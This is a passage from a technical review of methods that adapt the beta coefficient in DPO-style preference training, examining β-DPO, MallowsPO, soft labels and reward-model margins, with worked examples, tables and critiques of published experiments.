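The policy can also learn a shortcut from the high-gap data. Every chosen response comes from one source and every rejected response from another, so any consistent difference in style or length is enough to tell them apart. A control could use equally poor rejected responses from a different model, matched in length to the originals.

Replacing the rejected responses probably made the labels more reliable as well, because a human had already preferred the chosen response to a decent alternative, and it was now paired with a weak model's output. On this reading, cleaner labels called for a larger beta in the experiment. That fits Kruzhilov's noise analysis but contradicts *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which reserves a beta of 0.01 for extremely clean data and suggests 0.2 for noisy data.

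The experiment also used one beta for each whole dataset, whereas adaptive methods vary beta within a dataset. The results do not show that each pair in a mixed dataset would do best with the beta that suited its source, since all the pairs train the same network. A more direct test would be easy to run, because the experimenter knows where each pair in the mixture came from. One run would give the low-gap pairs a beta of 0.1 and the high-gap pairs 0.5, a second would swap the values, and both would be compared with a run using the best single beta. Wu and colleagues trained adaptive methods on mixtures, but they set beta from the measured margins, which tests the second and third premises together.

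When high-gap pairs made up 10%, 20% and 30% of these mixtures, ordinary DPO had win rates of 50.2%, 50.6% and 48.0%. At 40%, its win rate dropped to 29.2%. High-gap pairs may become harmful above some threshold, but there is only one win rate per mixture, so the drop could also come from a single bad run.

The learning rate is a smaller concern. The tolerance in Kruzhilov's model depends partly on gradient noise, which probably differs between datasets, so a sweep at one learning rate could give different best betas for reasons unrelated to data quality. But Wu and colleagues used Adam, which should hide most of this effect.

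### Evidence from other beta sweeps

Other papers have tuned beta on unusual data, but without a matched dataset of different quality for comparison. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to produce preference pairs, so many of the labels were close to arbitrary. With a beta of 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration used a beta of 5 and solved 13.56%, still worse than supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs.

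The paper suggests that such a large beta was probably needed because the pairs are noisy, which seems to be the opposite of Kruzhilov's prediction. But Kruzhilov's formula holds the KL coefficient constant, and noisy labels may be a good reason to raise it. If the labels are nearly random, following them does little to improve the policy, and a very large beta limits the damage. The result supports caution with bad labels, but it is little evidence for how to rank pairs that are all reasonably good.

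*TrueBrief* (2026), which trains small models to write faithful summaries, cites Wu and colleagues as a reason to tune beta on its own data. It tested five betas from 0.2 to 0.6 on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.634 to 0.651, with the highest at a beta of 0.5. If results on a dataset are this flat, adapting beta within the same range cannot improve them much.

Taken together, the sweeps make it likely that the best beta varies between datasets. They do not establish that data quality causes the variation, or whether beta should rise or fall as quality improves. They provide even less evidence about individual preference pairs.

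### Whether the implicit margin measures quality

An adaptive method also needs a way to distinguish pairs by quality. Wu and colleagues use the implicit reward margin $M$, raising beta for a batch when its average margin is high. This adds almost no computation, since DPO already computes the log-ratios. But $M$ depends on what the policy has learned from the labels so far, including the wrong ones.

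Wu and colleagues show that the margins spread out more as the share of high-gap pairs rises. The method depends on a stronger claim, that high-gap pairs are the ones with large margins.

To look for counterexamples, Lee and colleagues trained a policy on Anthropic HH using ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1, then examined pairs with extreme margins in the "helpful" part of the dataset. In one pair, a user who loves Bessie Smith's music asks about her background. The chosen response gives two Wikipedia links, while the rejected one tells a long story about her life. Lee and colleagues consider this close to a flipped label, but its margin is 88.0, so the policy gives the recorded preference a probability close to 1. A rule that raises beta with the margin would give this pair a high beta.

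In the other example, which has a margin of −43.2, the user asks how to make baguettes at home. The chosen response is a full recipe, and the rejected response recommends "this guide" without including a guide. Lee and colleagues regard the rejected response as clearly worse. By the reasoning of Wu and colleagues, the pair therefore has a high gap and should get a high beta, but its negative margin would give it a low beta.

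Both examples are less clear than they first appear. The biography of Bessie Smith is garbled (at one point her pregnant mother moves in with her), so an annotator might reasonably have preferred the links. The baguette recipe has no yeast and begins by boiling flour and water into a paste. Quite possibly, neither response deserved to win.

Lee and colleagues also chose the examples for their extreme margins, and two other extreme pairs, with margins of 30.4 and −12.0, fit Wu and colleagues' rule. A few hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate how often the margin is misleading. Wu and colleagues treat both tails of the margin distribution as outliers, and their method includes a filter that makes such pairs less likely to enter a batch. The counterexamples are therefore a stronger objection to setting beta for each pair without a filter than to setting it from a filtered batch average.

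A more serious problem is that Wu and colleagues interpret small margins in two ways. In motivating the method, they describe closely matched pairs as high-quality data that justifies a low beta. Later, they find that results improve markedly when they drop the 20% of pairs in each batch with the largest gradients, which are the pairs with the smallest margins. They explain that such pairs are particularly prone to flipped labels. Both explanations could be true of different pairs, but then the margin alone is not enough to distinguish an informative pair from a mislabelled one.

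### Whether an external reward model does better

A separate reward model avoids some of these problems because its scores do not change as the policy trains. Wu and colleagues tried two such models, PairRM and the larger ArmoRM, in place of the implicit margin. They applied their batch-level adjustment to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of the margin | Fixed beta | Adaptive beta | Gain |
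|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 44.4% | 46.0% | 1.7 |
| PairRM | 44.7% | 45.7% | 1.0 |
| ArmoRM | 53.7% | 54.9% | 1.2 |

The gains are no larger with an external model. This comparison is rough, however, because in the ArmoRM row, ArmoRM also ranked the responses used for training, which explains the higher baseline. With only 805 questions, differences of less than a point between the gains are too small to rank the three measures.

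Gao and colleagues compared external scores with their measure of difficulty. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative ArmoRM margins, but the distributions for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily, and the same was true of margins from GPT-4's ratings. External scores and the policy's implicit margin therefore seem to measure different things, because the external score estimates how much better one response is, while the implicit margin also depends on how easily that policy learns the pair. The external model is probably better for finding mislabelled pairs, but using ArmoRM to correct labels before DPO raised the LC win rate only from 15.1% to 15.4% on Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% on Llama-3-8B.

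### Pairs that are too difficult

Gao and colleagues also tested whether difficult pairs are worth training on, which bears on how an adaptive method should treat small margins. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller dataset with a reputation for quality. Some runs used all the pairs, either in random order or from easy to difficult. Others used only the easiest 50% (UltraFeedback) or 60% (Argilla), shuffled. They ran each setting with three seeds and used ArmoRM as the judge.

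In the easy-to-difficult runs, performance rose at first, then declined when training reached the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on those pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

To test whether mislabelling was the explanation, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in the Argilla data. Performance still declined. This rules out that nearly all the difficult pairs were mislabelled, but many of them could still have been. If half were, flipping all the labels would correct one half and spoil the other. When Gao and colleagues read the three most difficult pairs, they judged two to be mislabelled. In one, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is "Yes", but the chosen response is a paragraph about going to the World Cup.

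Their preferred explanation is that some pairs exceed the model's capacity. Pairs around the point where performance started to decline had correct labels but required skills such as long arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Larger models could also use more of the data. Across ten runs for each size of Qwen-2.5, the best share of the Argilla data was about 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B.

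Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The DPO baselines came from Meng and colleagues, so the comparison was not fully matched. Dropping the difficult pairs also lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to wrongly formatted answers and partly to the loss of mathematical examples. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

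These results seem to contradict the advice to use a low beta on small-margin pairs in order to make aggressive updates. But lowering beta also reduces the gradient weight of a pair that the policy ranks incorrectly. At a gap of −20, for example, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the weight from 0.088 to 0.037. A method that lowers beta on such pairs may therefore help because it gives them less weight, which is nearly the opposite of the stated reason. Lee and colleagues criticise Wu and colleagues' method for giving confusing examples too little gradient weight. If Gao and colleagues are right, the low weight is an advantage for at least the most difficult examples.

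Gao and colleagues kept beta at 0.01 throughout, so difficult pairs might still be useful at another value. A beta that low lets the policy move very far from the reference model to fit a pair it cannot really learn, and a larger one might have limited the harm.

### From measured quality to beta

Even a good measure of data quality would not by itself show that beta is the right thing to adjust. A small-margin pair may be informative, mislabelled or too hard for the model, and any rule that sets beta directly from the margin treats these cases alike. But an informative pair should have more influence, a mislabelled one should be relabelled or removed, and one that is too hard might be useful to a larger model.

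Changing beta is also an indirect way to reduce a pair's influence, because beta's effect on the gradient reverses as the gap grows. Removing the pair avoids this problem. To support adaptive beta specifically, an experiment would therefore have to compare it with a fixed beta on the full dataset and a fixed beta on the dataset without the most difficult pairs.

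## Beta set from the average reward margin of a batch

Wu and colleagues presented β-DPO, a training method that adjusts beta according to the reward margins, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The method drops about a fifth of the pairs in every batch, then computes one beta for the rest. Both steps use the implicit reward margin, so β-DPO needs no separate reward model. The rule originally set beta for each pair, but per-pair values made training unstable, so Wu and colleagues averaged it over the batch.

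### The algorithm

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs (64 by default) and compute each pair's margin with the baseline beta, $M_i = \beta_0 h_i$. The baseline is normally 0.1.
2. Update a running mean of the margins, $M_0$, and a running standard deviation, $s$. Each new value is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the figure for the current batch. (The usual symbol for the standard deviation is $\sigma$, which already stands for the logistic function here.)
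3. Give each pair a sampling weight from a bell curve centred on the running mean:

$$p(M_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s}\exp\Big(-\frac{(M_i - M_0)^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

4. Draw 80% of the batch at random without replacement, favouring pairs with a high sampling weight.
5. Compute beta from the average margin $\overline{M}$ of the pairs just drawn:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\overline{M} - M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

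6. Take a gradient step on the DPO loss of those pairs, $-\log\sigma(\beta_{\text{batch}}\,h_i)$.

The scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly beta reacts. At zero, beta stays at $\beta_0$ and only the filter is left. (The pseudocode in the paper cites the per-pair formula at step 5, but the text makes clear that the batch average is meant. It is less explicit about whether the average covers the whole batch or only the drawn pairs. The second reading fits better, since the stated purpose of the filter is to make the estimate of beta more accurate.)

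With a momentum of 0.9, a batch's influence on $M_0$ halves roughly every seven steps. $M_0$ therefore reflects mostly the last ten or so batches, about 640 of the 170,000 pairs in Anthropic HH, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a global mean. Because margins normally grow during training and $M_0$ grows with them, beta rises only when a batch has unusually large margins for that stage of training.

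### A worked batch

Suppose the baseline beta is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and a batch has five pairs, with margins of −4, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean margin is 2. Suppose also that $M_0$ was already 2, so the update leaves it unchanged, and that $s$ is 2 after its update. The table gives each pair's sampling weight, scaled so that the bell curve peaks at 1, and its gradient weight at two values of beta.

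| Margin | Gap h | Sampling weight | Gradient weight at beta 0.1 | Gradient weight at beta 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −40 | 0.01 | 0.098 | (dropped) |
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.012 | 0.0042 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.0047 | 0.00063 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.0018 | 0.000095 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.00067 | 0.000014 |

The filter keeps four of the five pairs. The one it leaves out is the pair at −4 about 96% of the time. The other four have a mean margin of 3.5, so

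$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = [1 + 0.6\,(3.5 - 2)]\times 0.1 = 0.19.$$

Without the filter, the mean would be 2 and beta would stay at 0.1, so dropping one outlier nearly doubles beta. A single pair matters much less in a batch of 64, but the example shows that the filter and the beta adjustment are not independent.

The larger beta weakens the gradient of all four remaining pairs, because their margins are past the turning point of 1.28, and it weakens pairs with larger margins more. The pair with a margin of 2 supplies 62% of the total gradient weight at a beta of 0.1 and 85% at 0.19. Late in training, a high batch beta therefore makes the update smaller, and most of that update comes from the pairs the policy separates least well. Near the start, when most margins are close to zero, the same increase in beta would make the update larger. Only the smaller late update fits the stated aim of being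 cautious with high-margin batches.

### When beta turns negative

Now suppose the pairs that survive the filter have a mean margin of 0 while $M_0$ is still 2. The formula gives $[1 + 0.6\,(0-2)]\times 0.1 = -0.02$. In general, beta is negative whenever

$$\overline{M} < M_0 - \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.6, a batch has to fall 1.67 below the running mean. With $\alpha$ at 1, a shortfall of 1 is enough.

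When beta is negative, the gradient weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ is also negative, so the step makes the rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one. At a gap of zero, a beta of −0.02 gives a weight of the opposite sign to that of a beta of 0.1 and one fifth its size.

How often this would happen depends on how widely the margins spread and how many pairs the average covers. If the margins had a standard deviation of 5, the mean of the 51 pairs kept from a batch of 64 would fall at least 1.67 below average in roughly 1% of batches. A standard deviation of 10 would raise this to about 12%. The risk is higher in small batches. With a standard deviation of 5 and six pairs kept from a batch of eight, it is about 21%. These rough estimates ignore how the filter narrows the spread, so the true rates should be lower.

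Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, lists unstable negative values among the main faults of β-DPO. The algebra supports this criticism, but Rho's restatement of the rule exaggerates the problem. It replaces the margin with the average log-ratio gap, omitting the factor $\beta_0$, which makes every deviation ten times larger when $\beta_0 = 0.1$. With a margin spread of 5, beta would then be negative in about 40% of batches. The formula is probably a notation error and not what Rho ran, since β-DPO was the strongest baseline in Rho's experiments.

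Wu and colleagues put no lower limit on beta in their equations or pseudocode, but one of their experiments suggests that their code may have one. In that experiment, they replaced the moving average with a fixed threshold and compared the win rates for six threshold values on Anthropic HH.

| Threshold $M_0$ | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0, 1 or 3 | 53–54% |
| Fixed at 5 | about 55.6% |
| Fixed at 7 | about 53% |
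| Fixed at 10 | almost 57% |
| Moving average | 57.07% |

In the run with a threshold of 10, every margin is zero at the first step, so an $\alpha$ of 0.6 would give a beta of $[1 + 0.6\,(0-10)]\times 0.1 = -0.5$. Training would then push the margins below zero and make beta more negative still, and nothing in the formula would stop this. The policy should end up preferring the rejected responses, but it had the best win rate of any fixed threshold. Either the code keeps beta positive, or this experiment used an $\alpha$ below 0.1, which would be well under the range that worked best elsewhere in the paper. Anyone using the method should check their implementation for a lower limit on beta and add a small positive one if it is missing.

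If the code does have a lower limit on beta, then with a threshold of 10 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6, beta would stay at that limit until the average margin passed 8.3. That may have taken most of the run or never happened. Training would then have been close to DPO with a small constant beta plus the filter, yet it scored within half a point of the full method.

Wu and colleagues conclude more modestly from the table that the moving average does as well as a tuned threshold and removes the need to search for one. That seems fair. Fixing the threshold also changes the method's behavior, because beta then rises as margins grow over the run, while the moving average offsets this growth.

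### What the filter removes

The filter targets pairs at both ends of the margin distribution. According to Wu and colleagues, the model has little left to learn from a pair with a very large positive margin, and a very negative margin may indicate a labelling error.

Although the sampling is random, it removes extreme pairs quite reliably. If the margins in a large batch follow a bell curve, keeping 80% of the pairs this way retains about 94% of those at the centre, 81% of those one standard deviation away, 31% at two standard deviations and 3% at three. In a run of one epoch, a dropped pair does not appear again.

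Rho objects that very high and very low margins may still carry a useful training signal. This objection is more serious at one extreme than at the other.

Removing pairs in the upper tail loses little because DPO already gives them almost no gradient. In the worked batch, the pair with a margin of 5 has a gradient weight of 0.00067 at the baseline beta, about one seventy-fifth of its weight at the start of training. Removing it hardly changes the update directly, but it does change beta by lowering the batch's average margin.

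The lower tail matters far more. With a gradient weight of 0.098, the pair at −4 would supply 84% of the batch's total gradient weight if the filter kept it and beta stayed at 0.1. Dropping it prevents most of the damage from that batch if its label is wrong, but removes the pair that the policy most needed to learn from if its label is right. The margin can't distinguish these cases, and an average win rate would not reveal a loss of specific skills, like the drop in mathematics that Gao and colleagues saw.

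On Anthropic HH, Wu and colleagues found that dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which have the smallest margins, worked better than dropping the 20% with the smallest gradients or 10% from each end. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing the pairs with the smallest margins, and that a symmetric filter also removes pairs that do little harm. They also report that dynamic beta improved results with these gradient-based filters, so dynamic beta and filtering do not depend on the bell curve.

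Rho's alternative keeps every pair and uses a trained reward model to weight each pair's loss. On Reddit TL;DR with a 7-billion-parameter model, Rho reports an advantage over β-DPO of about 5% at standard sampling temperatures and 11.3% when sampling was more random. But the method replaces β-DPO's filter, source of margins and batch-level beta together, so the comparison does not show that discarding pairs caused β-DPO's weaker results.

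### How much each part adds on Anthropic HH

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on Anthropic HH and used GPT-4 as the judge. They tested DPO, the full method, dynamic beta without the filter, and the filter with beta fixed at 0.1. The table gives win rates for the smallest and largest models, with the gain over DPO in percentage points.

| Method | 410M | Gain | 2.8B | Gain |
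|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19% | – | 51.51% | – |
| Dynamic beta only | 27.15% | 0.96 | 55.19% | 3.68 |
| Filter only | 29.03% | 2.84 | 53.42% | 1.91 |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.18% | 3.99 | 57.07% | 5.56 |

The separate gains add up to almost exactly the combined gain in both cases. The filter accounts for roughly three quarters of the improvement in the small model, while dynamic beta accounts for about two thirds in the large one. The 1.4-billion-parameter model looks more like the small one, since dynamic beta alone raised its win rate only from 42.78% to 43.51%, while the full method reached 48.67%.

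The paper's introduction mentions improvements of more than 10%, measured relative to DPO's win rate. For the smallest model, the win rate rises from 26.19% to 30.18%, a gain of 4.0 percentage points, or 15.2% in relative terms. For the two larger models, the gains are 5.9 and 5.6 points, or 13.8% and 10.8% in relative terms.

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to model capacity. They argue that a large model can learn the best policy by itself if beta is right, while a small one needs the filter's help. This is possible, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the effect of dynamic beta alone was slightly smaller at 1.4 billion parameters than at 410 million. The pattern therefore depends entirely on the 3.68 points at 2.8 billion.

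That number may not be very precise. The win rates come from a subset of the test prompts, and with 500 prompts, for example, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 2.2 points from sampling alone. Training adds more noise. In the fixed-threshold runs, moving the threshold from 5 to 7 lowered the win rate by more than 2 points, and moving it from 7 to 10 raised it by more than 3. There is no obvious reason for the method to work well at 5 and 10 but badly at 7, so differences of 2 or 3 points between single runs probably mean little. The full method gained 4 to 6 points on all three models, which is more convincing than the gains from dynamic beta alone.

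There is also reason to expect dynamic beta to have only a modest effect. In ordinary training, each batch is a random sample of the dataset and has about the same mixture of good and bad pairs, so batch averages differ mostly by chance. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 5, the mean of 51 pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.7. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, beta would then stay between about 0.06 and 0.14 two thirds of the time. Rho makes a related criticism, that a batch that contains both high and low margins, as almost every random batch does, gets one compromise value that suits neither.

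To test whether matching beta to each batch's average margin matters, a researcher could record the betas from a β-DPO run, shuffle them, and train again with the same filter, so that each batch gets a beta computed for some other batch. If the win rate stayed the same, the gain would come from random variation in beta or from a slightly different average beta, not from matching beta to the data.

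None of this applies to the filter, which acts on individual pairs and can therefore use differences that a batch average hides. The filter also produced most of the improvement for the smallest model, so it is odd that Wu and colleagues treat it as secondary. In slides about the method, they stress that they are not proposing a new way to filter data and that they include the filter because it makes training more stable.

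### Summarisation and sampling temperature

The second task was Reddit TL;DR, where GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the ones people had preferred. Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluation at several sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature, which is unrelated to beta, controls how random the model's choice of words is. At 0, the model always takes the most likely next token, and at 1, it samples from its full distribution.

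β-DPO was the only method with a win rate above 50% across the range of temperatures. Both of its parts improved on DPO, but the filter helped more, which Wu and colleagues put down to noisier data. They also report, apparently for this task, that DPO's win rate fell to 25% as the temperature rose to 1.0, while β-DPO still reached 54%. On Anthropic HH, too, β-DPO was ahead at every temperature.

A lead of 29 points is far larger than any in the HH table, and better preferences alone don't explain it. At a temperature of 1, unlikely tokens are sampled with the full probability the model assigns them, and one bad token can spoil a summary. A policy that concentrates its probability on a few good continuations samples fewer bad tokens. β-DPO may have produced a more concentrated policy, or one that stayed closer to the reference and so assigned less probability to strange text. Measuring the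 entropy and KL divergence of both policies would help decide between these explanations and would show whether DPO could be as robust with another fixed beta.

The result at high temperature may not matter much to someone deploying a model, since they can lower the temperature. The relevant comparison for them is between the methods at their own best temperatures, where the difference is smaller.

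### The scaling factor and the two meanings of rho

β-DPO adds three settings to DPO: the scaling factor $\alpha$, the momentum of the moving averages, and the filter ratio, $\rho$. Wu and colleagues left the momentum at 0.9 and varied the other two on Anthropic HH.

Wu and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0, although they define it as lying between 0 and 1. Dynamic beta beat a static one across the whole range, and performance typically peaked between 0.6 and 1.0, then declined. The decline is consistent with interference from negative or near-zero betas. At an $\alpha$ of 2.0, the formula gives a negative beta when a batch's average margin is more than 0.5 below the running mean. The published curves are exponentially smoothed, which makes the trend easier to see but hides how much neighbouring settings differ by chance.

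The paper uses the filter ratio $\rho$ in two ways, which could mislead anyone trying to reproduce the results. In the description of the method, $\rho$ is the share of pairs the filter keeps, with a default of 0.8. In the sweep, it runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and must be the share the filter removes. The best value in the sweep was 0.3 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 410-million-parameter one. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need stricter filtering, which makes sense only if a higher $\rho$ removes more pairs.

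The code seems to follow the second meaning. A repository listed on Ecosyste.ms as *A Novel Alignment Approach based on Information Fusion View* has instructions for running β-DPO, and its example command sets a "filtering ratio" of 0.2 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6. A user who entered the paper's default of 0.8 as the filtering ratio would probably discard four fifths of the data. According to the same instructions, training Pythia-2.8B takes about 2 hours 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs, after an hour and a half of supervised fine-tuning.

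Once the two meanings are separated, the sweep also shows that the default of removing 20% of the pairs was not the best choice for either model. The large model did best with 30% removed and the small one with 50%. Wu and colleagues describe β-DPO as insensitive to $\rho$ in the main text, but in the appendix they advise tuning $\rho$ for each application, which is safer, at least for small models.

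### Dynamic beta in IPO, KTO and SPPO

The same adjustment can be applied to other losses that have a beta. Wu and colleagues tested it on Anthropic HH with three of them: IPO, the squared-distance variant of DPO; KTO, which uses single responses marked desirable or undesirable; and SPPO, which is designed to find a policy that does well against any rival. Dynamic beta improved all three. The largest gain they mention is 17.9% for IPO, which was already the best of the group.

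These results make it less likely that the benefit is specific to DPO's loss. But the adjustment has different effects under different losses. In IPO, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.19 lowers the target gap, $1/(2\beta)$, from 5 to about 2.6, so a high-margin batch gets a more conservative target. The first steps are also smaller, whereas in DPO they are larger. IPO therefore matches the stated reasoning behind the rule better than DPO does.

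A very low beta is also more dangerous in IPO than in DPO. A beta close to zero gives a batch almost no effect on training in DPO, but in IPO it makes the target very large. The target is 25 at a beta of 0.02 and 500 at 0.001. At a beta of −0.02, the target becomes −25, and the squared loss pulls every pair in the batch toward a strong preference for the rejected response. A lower limit on beta is a sensible precaution in DPO, but it is almost essential in IPO, where it has to be well above zero.

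## Beta set for each pair from an outside estimate of quality

β-DPO measures quality with the policy's own margins, which change as the policy learns and can repeat its mistakes. Another approach is to estimate the quality of every pair before training starts, from something other than the policy's progress. The estimate then stays the same for the whole run, so people can inspect it in advance, and one bad update cannot distort the next beta. The drawbacks are that the estimate may be expensive and that training never corrects its errors.

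Researchers have tried four kinds of signal: the reference model's uncertainty about a prompt, the probability that a label is right, the margin from a separate reward model, and the judgement of other language models.

### Disagreement about the prompt

MallowsPO scales beta by how much people are likely to agree about a prompt. Its dispersion index, $\phi(x)$, comes from a 1957 model of rankings by Colin Mallows. The model has a central ranking, and other rankings become less likely the further they are from it. In one version, each pair of items ordered differently from the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by $\phi$. With three responses and an index of 0.5, the central ranking has a probability of 38% and its reverse has 5%. With an index of 1, all six rankings are equally likely.

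Chen and colleagues derive two losses from this model. MallowsPO-θ keeps DPO's logistic function and multiplies beta by $c(x) = -2\log\phi(x)$. MallowsPO-φ also replaces the logistic function with a different curve, so it changes more than beta.

Chen and colleagues prove that MallowsPO-θ is equivalent to DPO with a KL coefficient of $\beta c(x)$. Both responses to a prompt share this coefficient, so it is a prompt-level beta.

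The index itself is unknown, so in practice a measure of entropy replaces $c(x)$:

$$\hat c = -\phi^*\log\frac{\bar H}{\log k}$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the reference model's next-token predictions along the two responses, and $k$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The constant $\phi^*$ makes the average of $\hat c$ over the dataset equal to 1. This design is sensible because it keeps the average beta at the baseline and leaves no extra setting to tune.

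Suppose $\phi^*$ is 0.5 and the baseline beta is 0.1. For a pair on a factual question, the average entropy might be 10% of its maximum, which gives $\hat c = 1.15$ and a beta of 0.115. For an open-ended question, it might be 25%, which gives $\hat c = 0.69$ and a beta of 0.069. The estimate uses the tokens of both responses, so two pairs with the same prompt can get slightly different betas, but swapping which response is preferred would leave beta unchanged.

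The signal takes almost no extra compute, since DPO already runs the reference model on both responses. But entropy is only an indirect measure of human disagreement. It can be high for a question with one right answer if that answer can be worded many ways, and it is low for a stock reply whether or not people agree. For example, one of the supposedly low-disagreement prompts from Anthropic HH ends with the user writing "Thank you for this information." Chen and colleagues checked the estimate on artificial rankings, where it tracked the true dispersion. A better check would be to have several people label the same pairs and compare their disagreement with the estimate.

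### How much dispersion scaling helps

Dispersion scaling can only help if the prompts in a dataset differ in dispersion. On film reviews, nearly all the values of $\hat c$ were between 0.8 and 1.2, and MallowsPO-θ performed about the same as DPO. The values on Anthropic HH were more spread out. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on that dataset and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a DPO model. MallowsPO-θ won 57.7% of the comparisons at a beta of 0.1 and 50.7% at 0.5. On prompts from two other datasets, it won between 53% and 56%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 300 prompts, which would give a standard error of nearly 3 points, so most of these results are weak evidence individually, although all of them favour MallowsPO-θ.

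The experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct is more informative because both methods got the same search over beta and the learning rate. The training pairs came from five sampled responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked by ArmoRM. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Beta | Learning rate | DPO | MallowsPO-θ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 37.14% | 37.37% | +0.23 |
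| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 40.08% | 41.08% | +1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 27.42% | 29.65% | +2.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 36.09% | 37.66% | +1.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 40.56% | 39.75% | −0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000005 | 42.55% | 43.10% | +0.55 |

MallowsPO-θ scored higher than DPO in five of the six settings, and its average lead across all six was 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten seeds at the setting where both methods did best, and MallowsPO-θ had the higher mean and the smaller variance. The gain is probably real but small. Halving the learning rate at a beta of 0.01 improved DPO by 15 points, about twenty times the average gain from dispersion scaling.

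The same factor raised SimPO's LC win rate from 50.0% to 51.9% and IPO's from 43.4% to 44.7%. For both methods, Chen and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers instead of searching for better ones, so the baselines might have scored higher with tuning.

MallowsPO-φ did well in a different kind of test, a toy problem with five options and only 16 comparisons. As beta fell, DPO put nearly all its probability on one option, while MallowsPO-φ kept some probability on other good options. The problem had no prompt, so the result supports the different curve but isn't evidence for varying beta between prompts.

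### The probability that the label is right

A soft label replaces the recorded winner with a probability $p$ that the first response is better. If four of five annotators prefer it, $p$ could be 0.8. Geometric-averaged preference optimization (Furuta et al., 2024) uses this probability to scale the log-ratio gap.

The derivation is short. In place of the chosen response's log-ratio, use the weighted average $p\,\rho(y_w) + (1-p)\,\rho(y_l)$, and for the rejected response use the same average with the weights swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

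$$(2p-1)\big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big) = (2p-1)\,h,$$

so the loss is $-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\beta h\big)$ and the effective beta is $(2p-1)\beta$. A certain label leaves beta unchanged, while a probability of one half reduces it to zero and removes the pair.

The more common way to use a soft label keeps beta constant and takes a weighted average of two losses, $-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$. The two approaches have the same gradient at the first step but lead to very different gaps, as the table shows for a beta of 0.1.

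| Probability p | Effective beta | First gradient weight (both) | Gap for a sigmoid of 0.9, scaled beta | Best gap, averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 24 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 37 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 110 | 4 |

With the averaged loss, training on a doubtful pair widens the gap only until it reaches 4, where the model's preference probability is 60%, and narrows it if it grows further. With the scaled beta, training on the same pair always widens the gap, but weakly. Past a gap of about 25, the pair has a larger gradient weight than one with a certain label.

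Unlike the other methods here, soft labels can correct a wrong label. If the dataset records the wrong winner but $p$ is correct, the factor $2p-1$ is negative and training favours the better response. The result therefore depends on $p$ rather than on the recorded label. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so estimating $p$ requires more votes, a reward model or an AI judge.

### Margins from a separate reward model

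Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO) takes its signal from a reward model. The first step is to train this model on the preference pairs and compute the margin $m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ for each of them. A negative margin means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher. The second step is to run DPO on the same pairs with a weight on each pair's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w(m)\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad w(m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sigma\big(c(|m|)\,m\big)}{\sigma(m)} & m > -\tau \\[2ex] 1 & m \le -\tau \end{cases}$$

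The coefficient $c$ is large for small margins and small for large ones:

$$c(m) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}{1 + \dfrac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(m-\tau)}}$$

It starts close to $c_{\max}$, equals 1 at the threshold $\tau$, and approaches $c_{\min}$ beyond it. $\lambda$ sets how sharp the transition is. The table gives example weights for $c_{\max} = 4$ and $\tau = 7$, the values in one of Rho's experiments, with $c_{\min} = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ for simplicity.

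| Margin m | Coefficient c | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 3.97 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 3.97 | 0.07 |
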